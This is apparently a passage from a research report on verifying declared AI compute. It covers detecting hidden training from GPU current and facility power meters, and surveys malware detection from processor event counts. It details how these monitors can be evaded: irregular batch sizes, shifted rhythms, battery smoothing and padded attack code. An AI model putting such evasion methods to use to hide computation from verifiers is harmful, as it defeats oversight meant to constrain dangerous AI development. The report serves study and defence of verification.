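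The models had between 4 and 21 billion weights and ran on a single GPU. Developers spread larger models over many GPUs and commonly divide the weight update among them too, which would shorten the dip on each GPU. GPUs that wait for one another also produce dips unrelated to the update. Both effects could make training harder to recognise than it was here.

Gargiulo and Kulp adjusted the gradient accumulation so that every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. If a GPU updated its weights every ten seconds, a five-second recording started at random would miss the update about half the time. Longer recordings would largely solve this problem.

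The inference recordings are a more serious weakness because they show the GPU processing prompts but never generating tokens. This made the test harder in one respect, since processing a prompt is the same computation as the forward pass of training. But the GPU processed prompts in a continuous loop, without a real server's changes of pace. Token generation, like the weight update, is limited mostly by memory access, so a server that switches from a burst of prompts to a short stretch of generation might produce a dip much like the one the added rule is meant to detect. The honest recordings contain no such switch, so the rule's false-alarm estimate is probably the least reliable number in the study.

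Tom Kimpson checked part of this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on an H200 NVL with the same type of probe, including token generation, and rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's forests from their published recordings. The forests detected all the honest training and never classified token generation as training. The version that had learned from disguised training flagged 100% of prompt processing as training. The version that had learned only from honest work flagged 2.4% of it, but completely missed one of three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference. On his data, learning from disguised training fixed that miss but caused false alarms on ordinary work.

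Some of this failure may come from differences between the experiments. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, and his version of the method reached 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, rather than 97%. But a verifier's equipment and the operator's models would also differ from those in the laboratory, and neither forest's results indicated beforehand which way it would fail.

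### Comparing a GPU with its declared work

Kimpson mainly tested a different approach, which needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the GPU will do, and the verifier records that work on the same GPU. A statistical model learns only from these recordings and flags any five-second window that looks unlike them. When the declared work was token generation, prompt processing and idling, the model flagged at least 99.9% of windows of hidden training across five kinds of evasion. These did not include the disguised LoRA that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest to detect.

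The detector also ran as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, although in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the training began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised no alarms during the half hour of token generation, which is statistically compatible with a rate of as many as six false alarms an hour.

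An alarm from this monitor means the GPU is doing something undeclared, not necessarily training. The alarm was on almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and the monitor also flagged a run that calculated weight updates and then discarded them. A treaty that required operators to declare everything could use such alarms as nuclear inspectors use unexplained discrepancies. Harmful requests to a declared model might well raise no alarm.

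The recordings of declared work are also the easiest part to get wrong. When Kimpson used recordings from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of token generation on other days. When he left idling out of the recordings, it flagged 99.97% of idle time, an obvious failure. Mixing training into the recordings was worse because it caused missed detections, which are harder to notice. Once training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled inference. A verifier who tested the alarm by running known training would not have found this fault, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training.

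## Training detected by a power meter for a whole data centre

A verifier may not get close enough to clamp a probe around a GPU's power cable. It would be easier to install one meter where the electricity enters the building, or on the supply to a row of racks. In October 2026 Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter at a data centre whose operator had declared inference and some small training jobs. They tested whether the meter could reveal that the operator had replaced the inference with one large training run. The meter records only total power, so their detector relies on the cycle of synchronised training, which repeats about once a second.

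### Why a whole data centre pulses

The cycle is barely visible on one GPU. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, it drew about 370 watts and varied by only a few watts with the training steps. A single GPU never has to wait for others. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a study by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports large power swings in runs that synchronise tens of thousands of GPUs.

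The swings are large because the GPUs' power use changes at the same time. If 10,000 GPUs each vary by 200 watts in step, the total varies by 2 megawatts. If they varied independently, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically vary by about 200 × √10,000 watts, or 20 kilowatts. When Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B, power use across the data centre fluctuated by tens of megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

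The equipment between the GPUs and the meter probably does not smooth out a cycle this slow. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of how data centres behave on the electricity grid, reports that power supplies stop a facility's load from changing in less than about 50 milliseconds.

Kimpson and colleagues took their model of the training signal from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of grid stability. In that model, the length of each step varies randomly by about 10%, which blurs the rhythm but leaves its average rate unchanged. Kimpson and colleagues added the slower drift that faltering GPUs and network links cause.

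The obvious detector, which looks for a peak at one fixed frequency, misses many training runs whose rhythm slowly changes. In the simulation, it detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, 59% when the rate typically varied by 0.1 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), and 23% when it varied by 0.4 Hz.

### Following the rhythm as it drifts

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint tone whose pitch drifts. It has three steps:

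1. **Spectrogram.** The detector cuts a five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. **Normalisation.** It divides each strength by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. The result, *L*, is 0 for a typical frequency and 2 for one that is about 7.4 times as strong. A general surge in activity raises all the frequencies together, so it does not look like a rhythm.
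3. **Best path.** It picks one frequency in each frame so as to collect the highest total of *L*, but pays a penalty whenever it moves to another frequency.

The score is

*V* = (1/*n*) × max [ Σ *L*(*k*<sub>*j*</sub>, *j*) − *λ* Σ |*k*<sub>*j*</sub> − *k*<sub>*j*−1</sub>| ]

where *n* is the number of frames and *k*<sub>*j*</sub> is the position, from 1 to 23, of the frequency chosen in frame *j*. The maximum is over all possible paths. The penalty *λ* is 1 for each position moved. Neighbouring frequencies are 0.0625 Hz apart.

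These invented values of *L* cover three frames and three of the 23 frequencies:

| Frequency | Training, frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Inference, frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 Hz | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

For training, the best path starts at 0.875 Hz and moves up one position in the second frame. Its values sum to 2.0 + 2.2 + 1.9 = 6.1. Subtracting the penalty of 1 for the move gives a score of 5.1 ÷ 3 = 1.70. Staying at 0.9375 Hz throughout would incur no penalty but score only 1.53.

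For inference, the peaks jump between frequencies. Following all three would gain 3.9 but lose 4 in penalties. The best path stays at 0.875 Hz and scores 2.3 ÷ 3 = 0.77.

With the full 36 frames, the detector raises an alarm when *V* exceeds about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues chose this threshold so that 1% of simulated five-minute windows of the declared workload would exceed it. In both the honest and the dishonest case, eight small training and fine-tuning jobs took a tenth of the power, so the threshold allows for their weak rhythms.

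The detector flagged every window of undisguised training when the rate wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of windows when it wandered by 1.5 Hz, the most extreme case. The false-positive rate is less certain than the detection rate. At the threshold used, the detector wrongly flagged 2 of 200 honest windows, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

### The meter it needs

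The meter must take readings often enough and must not average each one over too long a period. Suppose a data centre draws 10 megawatts for 0.65 seconds and 7 megawatts for 0.35 seconds, then repeats. Any one-second stretch contains exactly one cycle, wherever it begins, so a meter that averages over one second always shows

0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 7 = 8.95 megawatts

and the rhythm disappears completely. With a half-second average, the reading still moves between 10 and 7.9 megawatts. In general, averaging over *τ* seconds multiplies the size of a smooth cycle of *f* Hz by |sin(π*fτ*) ÷ (π*fτ*)|, which is 0 when both are 1 and about 0.64 when *τ* is 0.5.

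The detection rate in the simulation was 94% with half-second averages and 32% with one-second averages. The second rate stayed above zero because some runs had a rhythm that was not exactly 1 Hz.

The detector also needs at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, it found only 33% of runs. At two, a rhythm faster than 1 Hz still appears in the readings, but at a false, lower frequency, which the detector follows. A 1.3 Hz cycle, for instance, shows up at 0.7 Hz. Many instruments prevent this by filtering out fast changes before sampling. A meter with such a filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

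This is a modest requirement. Grid operators already use phasor measurement units, which commonly report 30 or 60 times a second. PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) rates them as highly effective for slow oscillations. A verifier with access to grid measurements might not need to enter the site, but would depend on the grid operator's honesty.

### What concealment costs

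Kimpson and colleagues assumed that an operator who wants to hide training knows the detector and its threshold but cannot tamper with the meter. They simulated eight strategies for hiding it. Four alter the timing or length of the training steps, one moves the rhythm to another frequency, two smooth the shape of the cycle, and one mixes the training run with other work.

The detector still flagged at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of the 46 settings tested for these strategies. Two of the exceptions used irregular timing. One hid 24% of windows but made each token take 2.6 times as long to process, and the other hid 12% but made each token take 4.8 times as long. The third exception, extreme variation in the amount of work per step, hid 55% of windows without slowing the processing.

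When the hidden run was mixed with other work, the detector flagged every window, even when the run used only a fifth of the power. But the other four fifths went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, whose own rhythms may have contributed to the alarms. A company with a secret run would more likely mix it with inference for customers, and this test does not show whether the detector would find a run that used a fifth of the power in that mix. In a separate test, three classifiers more elaborate than this detector caught a run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work.

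Varying the work per step makes training less efficient. The GPUs process as many tokens as before, but the model learns less from each token in a very large batch. Kimpson and colleagues measured this loss by training a model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens, with and without the disguise. The version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more compute than undisguised training to reach the same quality.

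A later version kept the average amount of work per step unchanged. It hid 73% of windows and needed only 93% more compute, since undisguised training would have produced an equally good model from about 207 million tokens instead of 400 million. Retuning the training settings reduced the extra compute to 81%. Because this version was more effective and needed less extra compute, the 267% figure matters little, and an evader would need roughly twice the compute of an undisguised run.

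It is hard to know whether this would hold for a frontier model, because the penalty depends on how the batches compare with a critical size, above which extra examples add little, and that size differs between models. For the less effective version, the theory that Kimpson and colleagues used predicts a penalty of 53% to 184%, depending on the critical size. At the critical size they measured, it predicts 163%, well below the 267% they found. A government that badly wanted a forbidden model might also accept double the cost.

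Kimpson and colleagues recovered some of the hidden windows with a detector that added up the evidence from all paths instead of taking only the best one. Detection rose from 45% to 61% for the less effective disguise and from 28% to 36% for the more effective one.

### From five minutes to a whole run

A frontier training run lasts weeks or months, which gives the verifier many chances to catch it. But a day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate per window would raise about three false alarms a day. If one alarm were enough to accuse the operator, and the windows were independent, an honest operator would have a 94% chance of being accused on any given day.

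Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the windows into a running total of evidence. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows of the declared workload and calculate

*p* = (1 + number that score at least as high) ÷ 5,001

The verifier converts each *p* into a multiplier, *e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*). A window in the top 1% gets a multiplier of 5, one in the top quarter gets 1, and the least suspicious gets 0.5. The verifier multiplies these numbers together as the windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

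Five windows in a row at the 1% level would raise an alarm, because each has a multiplier of 5 and their product, 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125, exceeds the threshold of 1,000. Two windows that beat all 5,000 comparisons would also be enough, because each has a multiplier of about 35. In an honest data centre the multipliers average 1, so the product does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, the test raised three false alarms.

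For the two disguises that vary the work per step, it caught these shares of 200 simulated runs:

| Time watched | Disguise that hides 55% of windows | Disguise that hides 73% of windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Watching for longer than a day would hardly raise the share of runs detected above 87%. Of the 26 undetected runs, 25 had multipliers that did not tend to increase the product, so this test would not catch them even over several months. These runs went undetected largely because of their rates, which the simulation had chosen at random. An operator who knew the detector could choose a rate that helps avoid detection, which could reduce the chance of being caught to far below 87%.

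The guarantee about false alarms also assumes that honest windows are independent. In a real data centre, a machine might produce a faint rhythm for weeks. Every window would then look slightly suspicious for the same reason, and the product would keep growing.

### Rhythm without training

Because any persistent rhythm of about the right frequency can trigger the detector, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training:

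- a decoy that goes through all the motions of training but discards each weight update
- a program that calculates gradients but never uses them
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a power controller that switches back and forth
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

They used three classifiers that each combined several features of the power trace, and all three labelled at least 97% of the traces from each of these loads as training. This is partly because they built the simulation so that the decoy's power trace is identical to that of training. Still, a detector that measures only power cannot separate two activities with the same power trace, even if it samples faster.

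An evader has no reason to run a decoy, so the main concern is honest operators. Servers that only process prompts or work through a large batch of test questions could plausibly have a regular power cycle. Hardware can also cause one. Power management in the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured produced a 0.31–0.45 Hz cycle whenever the load varied. This cycle should matter less in a large data centre, because the cards' controllers are not synchronised and their swings mostly cancel.

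The verifier could list each site's known harmless rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with interference from their instruments. Somebody would have to inspect the hardware to draw up the list, and an operator who knew the list could shift a training run's rhythm to one of the ignored frequencies.

The rhythm also does not show how much computation a run has used, and total energy is a poor guide to that. Suppose 100 units of declared work could take between 100 and 140 joules, depending on the data and the chip's settings. An operator who does the work with 100 joules can use another 40 on hidden work without exceeding the maximum for the declared work alone.

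*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the same researchers, measured how wide this gap could be on A100s. In the worst case, the verifier could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster. A deliberately designed schedule hid at least 41%. The 116% limit fell to 5.9% under the tightest conditions they considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work.

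### Simulated and real data centres

All of Kimpson and colleagues' detection rates come from simulated power traces. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements, including reports of oscillations near 1 Hz that grid monitors had linked to AI data centres. However, the measurements they needed from the newest facilities were not public. Ko and Zhu did not model inference because they expected it to run on separate, low-power equipment.

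Kimpson and colleagues have not compared their model of inference with a real server. They deliberately made it noisy by treating all inference as running on one server, whereas the fluctuations of many independent servers would largely cancel. This probably made detection harder than it would be in practice. But they also gave inference no rhythm, which is what distinguishes it from training in the simulation.

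Measurements from a real site raise further doubts. In July 2025, engineers at Dominion Energy, an electricity company in Virginia, noticed power swings of 10–15 megawatts after a line failure and suspected that the grid had become unstable. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced the swings to a 100-megawatt data centre, where they had occurred before the failure.

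Mishra and colleagues then examined about a year of records. The data centre had a rhythm of 0.7 Hz in its first summer and 0.4 Hz almost a year later, but the most common rhythm was 0.2 Hz. Each rhythm lasted at least several days. This is good evidence that a data centre's rhythm can be strong enough to measure from the grid, but they did not identify the computation that caused it.

Either explanation points to a weakness in the detector. If the rhythm came from training, its most common rate was below the 0.3–1.7 Hz range that the detector searches. Otherwise, an ordinary data centre can produce a training-like rhythm for days at a time.

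Some very large runs should also produce slow rhythms. Suppose 16,000 H100s train a model with 400 billion weights on batches of 16 million tokens. At 6 operations per weight and token, each step takes 3.84 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. If each GPU performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a step lasts about six seconds, which gives a frequency of 0.17 Hz. A sharp six-second cycle also produces weaker rhythms at multiples of its frequency, which the detector might find. The verifier could also search lower frequencies, but would need longer frames. Neither approach would help with training methods that rarely synchronise the GPUs, which Kimpson and colleagues exclude from their claims.

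Better public measurements are starting to appear. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) contains detailed power recordings of fine-tuning and inference, but at the level of GPUs rather than a whole facility. In November 2026, Cheerla found that studies of workload-driven power swings still relied almost entirely on load profiles that were synthetic or derived from computer telemetry. The companies that train frontier models have better data. *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, reports that Choukse and colleagues used production data to demonstrate the problem of power swings.

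### Storage that flattens the signal

An operator could hide the rhythm without changing the training. A battery or other energy store would supply power during the calculation phase and recharge during the exchange, so a meter on the grid side of the store would record a steady load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this, but they acknowledge that a large enough store would erase the signal.

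To flatten a 30-megawatt swing with the 0.65- and 0.35-second phases used above, the store would have to hold only about 1.9 kilowatt-hours, far less than an electric car's battery. The expensive part is the electronics, which would have to absorb almost 20 megawatts at a time. The store would also lose energy and wear out a little on each of some 30 million cycles a year.

Honest operators also have reasons to install equipment that smooths power swings. Southern Company, an electricity company in the southeastern United States, limits these swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. A verifier therefore could not treat smoothing as evidence of cheating.

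Kimpson and colleagues propose moving the meter, or adding a second one, between the energy store and the GPUs, where the load still rises and falls. A meter on the store would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if the store is inside the racks, the verifier needs access much closer to the chips and loses the advantage of a single meter at the edge of the building.

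Some GPUs already smooth their own power draw. NVIDIA describes controls on its GB200 systems that limit how fast power can change and set a minimum level. When the GPUs do the smoothing, there is no separate energy store to meter. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator who partly or wholly filled in the dips between calculation phases, and the detector still flagged every window. However, they did not model NVIDIA's controls or test the detector on a machine that uses them.

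## Malware detected from processor event counts

Training detectors identify a kind of computation. Since 2013, security researchers have tried to judge whether a program is harmful from similar measurements, which is more ambitious. They look for malware, such as viruses, spyware and ransomware (which encrypts files and demands payment for the key). Malware usually runs on a computer's main processor, the CPU, so researchers use the CPU's counters instead of a GPU's.

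CPUs contain performance counters, small circuits that count events inside the chip while a program runs. Programmers use them to find out why software is slow. One such event is a cache miss, when the processor needs data that is not in its cache, a small, fast memory, and has to wait for the main memory. Another is a branch misprediction, when the processor guesses wrongly which instructions come next and has to throw work away. *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) reports that one AMD design can count 130 kinds of event, but only six at a time, and that one Intel design can count 196, but only four at a time.

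In *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection* (2013), Demme, Maycock and colleagues expected processor event counts to expose malware that antivirus software misses. Antivirus software often looks for known pieces of code, so malware authors rewrite the code. But spyware that collects a phone's location still has to collect it after a rewrite, and should go through similar phases of activity.

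### Known malware and unusual behaviour

Demme and colleagues reported that, after studying a few variants of each malware family on Android devices and Intel computers running Linux, they could detect many other variants of the same family. Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues (2026) put the accuracy at 90% in *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters*. However, according to Zhou and colleagues, precision ranged from 25% to 100% depending on the family, with a median of about 80%, and Demme and colleagues gave no detection rates.

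This approach needs examples of related malware. It also works poorly when an attacker takes over a legitimate program, for instance through a web page that exploits a browser bug. A detector that recognises programs would correctly identify the browser but could miss the attack.

Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2014), in *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features*, trained a classifier on clean use of Internet Explorer 8 and flagged departures from that normal behaviour. The classifier needed no examples of malware, so it could in principle detect new attacks. They recorded four event counts every 512,000 instructions. Attacked and clean readings looked much alike at first because most counts were close to zero. Applying a mathematical transformation that stretches small values and combining four successive readings each made the differences easier to detect.

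They scored the detector by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen malicious sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With one set of four events, the attack's three stages had very different scores:

| Stage | What the attacker's code does | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Reuses fragments of existing code to switch off a protection | 0.678 |
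| Download | Fetches the main malicious program | 0.995 |
| Payload | Runs that program, for example to control the computer remotely | 0.823 |

The entry stage took only 2,182 instructions on average, less than half a percent of one reading, so the browser's own activity swamped it.

In their best result for Internet Explorer, Tang and colleagues caught every sample of the attack with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. Each sample was a group of only four readings, and a processor that executes a billion instructions a second produces almost 2,000 readings, or nearly 500 groups, every second. At a rate of 1.1%, about five of these groups would cause false alarms. A usable monitor would therefore have to wait for several alarms in a row. This is feasible because the attack typically lasted nearly 20 readings, but an unusual web page might also cause several alarms in a row.

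The download code stood out because its counts were unusually low for all four events. Attackers keep this code small, often under 300 bytes, so that it does not overwrite itself or crash the browser. The detector therefore detected a compact style of code that attackers needed at the time. An attacker who misused the browser's ordinary functions would not need such code.

Tang and colleagues also tested an attacker who pads the download code with useless instructions to make its counts look normal. In the worst case, this lowered the detector's score by 6.5%. They thought mixing the attack with the browser's own code would be more dangerous but very hard, and did not try it.

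### Programs that the classifier had not met

Zhou and colleagues doubted that low-level counts could reveal malware, and criticised earlier studies for testing classifiers on recordings of the same programs used to train them. They ran 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs 32 times each, for a minute at a time, on ordinary Windows 7 machines. They then split the recordings into training and test data in two ways. The easier split allowed recordings of the same program in both sets, while the harder one tested the classifier only on programs it had not been trained on.

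They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and detection rate. The table shows four of their six classifiers, first for a single test and then averaged over 1,000 repeats with different splits:

| Classifier | Single test, familiar programs | Single test, new programs | Average, familiar programs | Average, new programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
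| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| AdaBoost | 75.0% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 73.7% |

New programs made the results only barely worse on average, but less predictable (the random forest's scores varied 1.8 times as much). New programs looked much harder in the single test, especially for the neural network, whose detection rate fell from 75% to 22%, but that drop was mostly due to an unlucky split of the data.

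Familiarity with a program helped surprisingly little, given that in the easier test the classifier had typically seen about 29 of a program's 32 recordings. Perhaps the counts vary so much between runs that even a known program is hard to recognise. The malware also belonged to 35 families, so most of the new programs probably had relatives in the training data. The experiment therefore does not show how well a classifier would do on a new family.

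Zhou and colleagues' best case against practical use is the number of false alarms. They calculate that their detector would flag 198 of the 1,323 programs in a standard Windows 7 installation. To get this figure, they took the share of alarms that were false, 15%, and applied it to all harmless programs, which confuses two different rates. The conclusion survives the mistake. In the single test on new programs, the random forest had a detection rate of 78.4% and a precision of 84.4%, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless recordings. Its false-positive rate was therefore

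78.4% × (1 ÷ 0.844 − 1) ≈ 14.5%

which would mean about 192 false alarms on the same installation.

Two features of the experiment make its scores hard to interpret. Harmless programs had internet access and, if they had a window, simulated mouse clicks and typing, while the malware had neither. Zhou and colleagues say the difference in network access did not affect the measurements, but a classifier might have learned to recognise the test conditions. On the other hand, they chose their six events by how compactly the events summarised the counts of seven ordinary office programs, not by how well they separated malware from other software, so a better choice might have raised the scores.

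In a follow-up, *A Cautionary Tale* (2021), Zhou, Gupta and colleagues say that many later researchers avoided the shortcomings identified in their earlier work. It is unclear whether this is true of the paper by Zeraatkar and colleagues, which dates from a 2024 conference but appeared online in August 2026. It compares 18 types of classifier on 3,700 harmful and 3,700 harmless samples. The best, a random forest, reached 98.3% accuracy with 16 event counts, 95.6% with four and 89.2% with two. Logistic regression reached only 79.4% with 16.

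Four counters are nearly as good as 16, which is useful to know because a processor would have to run the program several times to collect all 16. But the 98.3% result does not refute Zhou and colleagues' 2018 criticism. Zeraatkar and colleagues put 70% of the samples in the training data and 30% in the test data, and they do not say whether they kept samples of the same program together. They summarise Zhou and colleagues' objection to splitting a program's samples between the two sets, but do not say how their own data avoids the problem. They also leave evasion for future work.

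### Counts that change from run to run

A program's counts vary between runs because other programs interrupt it and its activity starts slightly earlier or later. Zhou and colleagues reduced this noise by adding up the counts within each of 32 equal stretches of a run, but could not remove it.

Virtual machines make the problem worse. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others, and most of the machines that cloud companies rent out are virtual. Zhou and colleagues ran two standard test programs ten times on a real machine and ten times on a virtual machine running on it. No event gave identical counts in both settings, and most of the counts were only weakly correlated. A classifier trained in one setting might therefore do badly in the other.

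Tang and colleagues made all their measurements in virtual machines. Running the detector on the same virtual machine as the browser interfered with detection, and the AUC for the download stage fell from 0.995 to 0.918.

### Ransomware inside a text editor

Zhou and colleagues then hid ransomware in Notepad++, a popular text editor. When started, the modified editor also encrypted the user's pictures, one every five seconds. They trained the same six classifiers on 90% of their collection and tested them on recordings of the original and modified editors. Five classifiers had a precision of 0%, meaning they correctly flagged none of the ransomware recordings. AdaBoost's precision was 51%, about what random guessing would give if half the recordings were of the modified editor.

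The editor's own activity hid the extra work. This disguise was easy because it required no knowledge of the detector and no adjustment of the counts. Zhou and colleagues tested only one program and one rate of encryption, so a faster attack might have been visible. But even if the counters revealed encryption perfectly, a detector could not use them to tell ransomware from people encrypting their own files for protection. Both use the same calculations and differ in who holds the key, which does not affect processor events.

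### Detectors that switch at random

In 2017, Khasawneh and colleagues showed that an attacker could build a working copy of a detector by observing its outputs, then add instructions to malware until the copy classified it as harmless. They proposed RHMD, which switches randomly among several detectors so that the attacker never knows which one is active. Zhou and colleagues note that Khasawneh's team collected its data with software that tracks each instruction, not from real counters, so the measurements lacked much of the noise described above.

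Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020), in *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, tested a similar defence that also changes which events it counts. They first attacked two fixed classifiers by generating extra processor events alongside the malware. Precision fell from 76% to 54% for a decision tree and from 72% to 51% for a neural network. Random switching restored up to 99.4% of the original accuracy, which was only about 76% for the two classifiers.

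Kuruvila and colleagues calculate that an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the exact combination of classifiers and events, but the attacker doesn't need to guess it if one disguise works against most of the detectors. The modified Notepad++ defeated five classifiers at once, although all five used the same events. A successor to RHMD chose its switching pattern mathematically and caught some of the malware that RHMD had missed. According to Zeraatkar and colleagues, its designers acknowledged that an attacker who knew the whole system could still evade it, with effort that grows in proportion to the number of detectors.

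### Power readings on embedded devices

Detection should be easier on a machine that runs only a few programs. Embedded computers, such as those in drones and hospital equipment, often run the same software for years. In *Using Power-Anomalies to Counter Evasive Micro-Architectural Attacks in Embedded Systems*, Wei, Aysu and colleagues monitored the power use of one such computer. They intended the detector to sit in a separate device, such as a smart battery, so that malware could not tamper with it.

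The detector learned only from four harmless programs: face detection, video encoding, a cryptographic calculation and robot navigation. It took 200 power readings a second and made a decision every half second. Wei and colleagues tested it on three kinds of attack that exploit the hardware itself:

- **Rowhammer**, or memory hammering, reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The attacker can use this to gain control of the machine.
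- **A covert channel** lets two programs that are not allowed to communicate signal to each other, for example by filling or emptying a shared cache.
- **Spectre** makes the processor touch secret data while it is guessing what to do next, then recovers the data from traces in the cache.

Undisguised attacks were easy to detect. When the harmless program was face detection, the two better classifiers caught 99% of attack samples with false-positive rates below 0.8%. At two decisions a second, a 0.8% rate could produce up to about 1,400 false alarms a day. Wei and colleagues expect a larger system to combine the alarms with those from other devices and detectors.

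They then tried to make each attack's power use look like face detection. An attacker could do this by dividing the attack into small pieces and adjusting the power in between, at the price of working more slowly:

| Attack | Speed without disguise | Speed with the strongest disguise | AUC of the two classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory hammering | Fast enough to flip bits | Too slow to flip bits | Attack fails |
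| Covert channel | 7,574 bits a second | 209 bits a second | 0.59 and 0.69 |
| Spectre | 7.1 bits a second | 1 bit a second | 0.91 and 0.87 |

Only the covert channel came close to evading detection. According to the paper's summary, Spectre can evade detection if it runs seven times slower, but with an AUC of about 0.9 the detector would still catch many samples. Spectre stopped working when it was slowed further.

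How much a 36-fold slowdown helps depends on how much data the attacker needs. At 209 bits a second, leaking a megabyte takes more than ten hours instead of about 18 minutes, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key still takes little more than a second.

These results apply to one type of circuit board and four programs. Scores were slightly lower for robot navigation, which runs several processes at once, and the simplest of the three classifiers failed even on undisguised attacks. A laptop or cloud server runs far more varied software, so an attacker would have many more harmless patterns to imitate, and the detector's baseline for normal activity would be much less precise.

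### Attacks that need unusual hardware activity

Memory hammering is hard to hide because the damage comes from the hardware activity itself, which must meet the same timing limits whatever the program or its purpose. On Wei and colleagues' board, the attack was unlikely to work if more than 200 nanoseconds passed between two reads. It also had to continue for up to 64 milliseconds, far longer than the interval between power readings.

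*A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Foreman, 2018) describes ANVIL, a defence that counts cache misses because reads that the cache can answer never reach the memory rows. If there are too many misses, ANVIL checks whether the reads are concentrated on a few rows, then refreshes the rows beside them. The refresh prevents damage to those neighbouring rows and does no harm if the alarm was false. ANVIL can therefore tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable if each alarm led to an accusation.

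The browser attack's entry stage also produces a distinctive pattern of processor events, although Tang and colleagues' detector was too coarse to measure it well. This stage strings together fragments of existing code that each end in a return instruction. Processors predict where a return will lead, and in such a chain the prediction is almost always wrong. SIGDROP, another defence in Foreman's survey, looks for a run of wrong predictions with six or fewer instructions between them, which ordinary programs rarely produce.

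Other attacks put no such demands on the hardware:

| Attack | What it requires of the hardware | Can it run slowly? | Do harmless programs do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory hammering | Very rapid reads of the same rows | No | Rarely |
| Covert channel | Changes in the use of a shared cache or memory link | Yes, but it carries less data | Often, without a message |
| Ransomware | Encryption of many files | Yes | Yes |
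| Reading a forbidden file | A few ordinary operations | Yes | Constantly |

A computer finds, loads and displays a salary record in the same way whether the payroll department opens it or a colleague does so without permission. The breach could therefore show up in an access log but not in counts of cache misses.

Heartbleed was a bug in widely used encryption software that let an attacker get a server to send back more data than it should, which could include passwords from the server's memory. The attacker sent a routine message with a false length and supplied no code. Foreman describes an attempt to detect the attack from event counts. Copying extra data takes extra work, so a large theft should leave some trace, but a small one would be hard to tell from an ordinary reply.

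### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments measured an AI workload, but they help explain why detectors of AI training did better than malware detectors on examples outside their training data. Training programs all calculate how to change a model's weights, so a classifier can learn something that new examples share. Malware is much more varied, and a keylogger and ransomware have little in common except that the computer's owner does not want them. Cryptocurrency miners are unusual because their calculations are distinctive, but they are malicious only when they run without the owner's consent.

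Training is easier to hide than memory hammering, however, because hammering fails if it slows down. A slow training run still produces a model, so someone could disguise it the way an attacker disguises the covert channel, by accepting a lower speed.

Harmful inference is more like the forbidden file, because the GPU performs the same kinds of operation whatever the task. A server also processes many customers' requests together, so a single harmful request would make up only a small part of the GPU's activity, much as the ransomware did in Notepad++.

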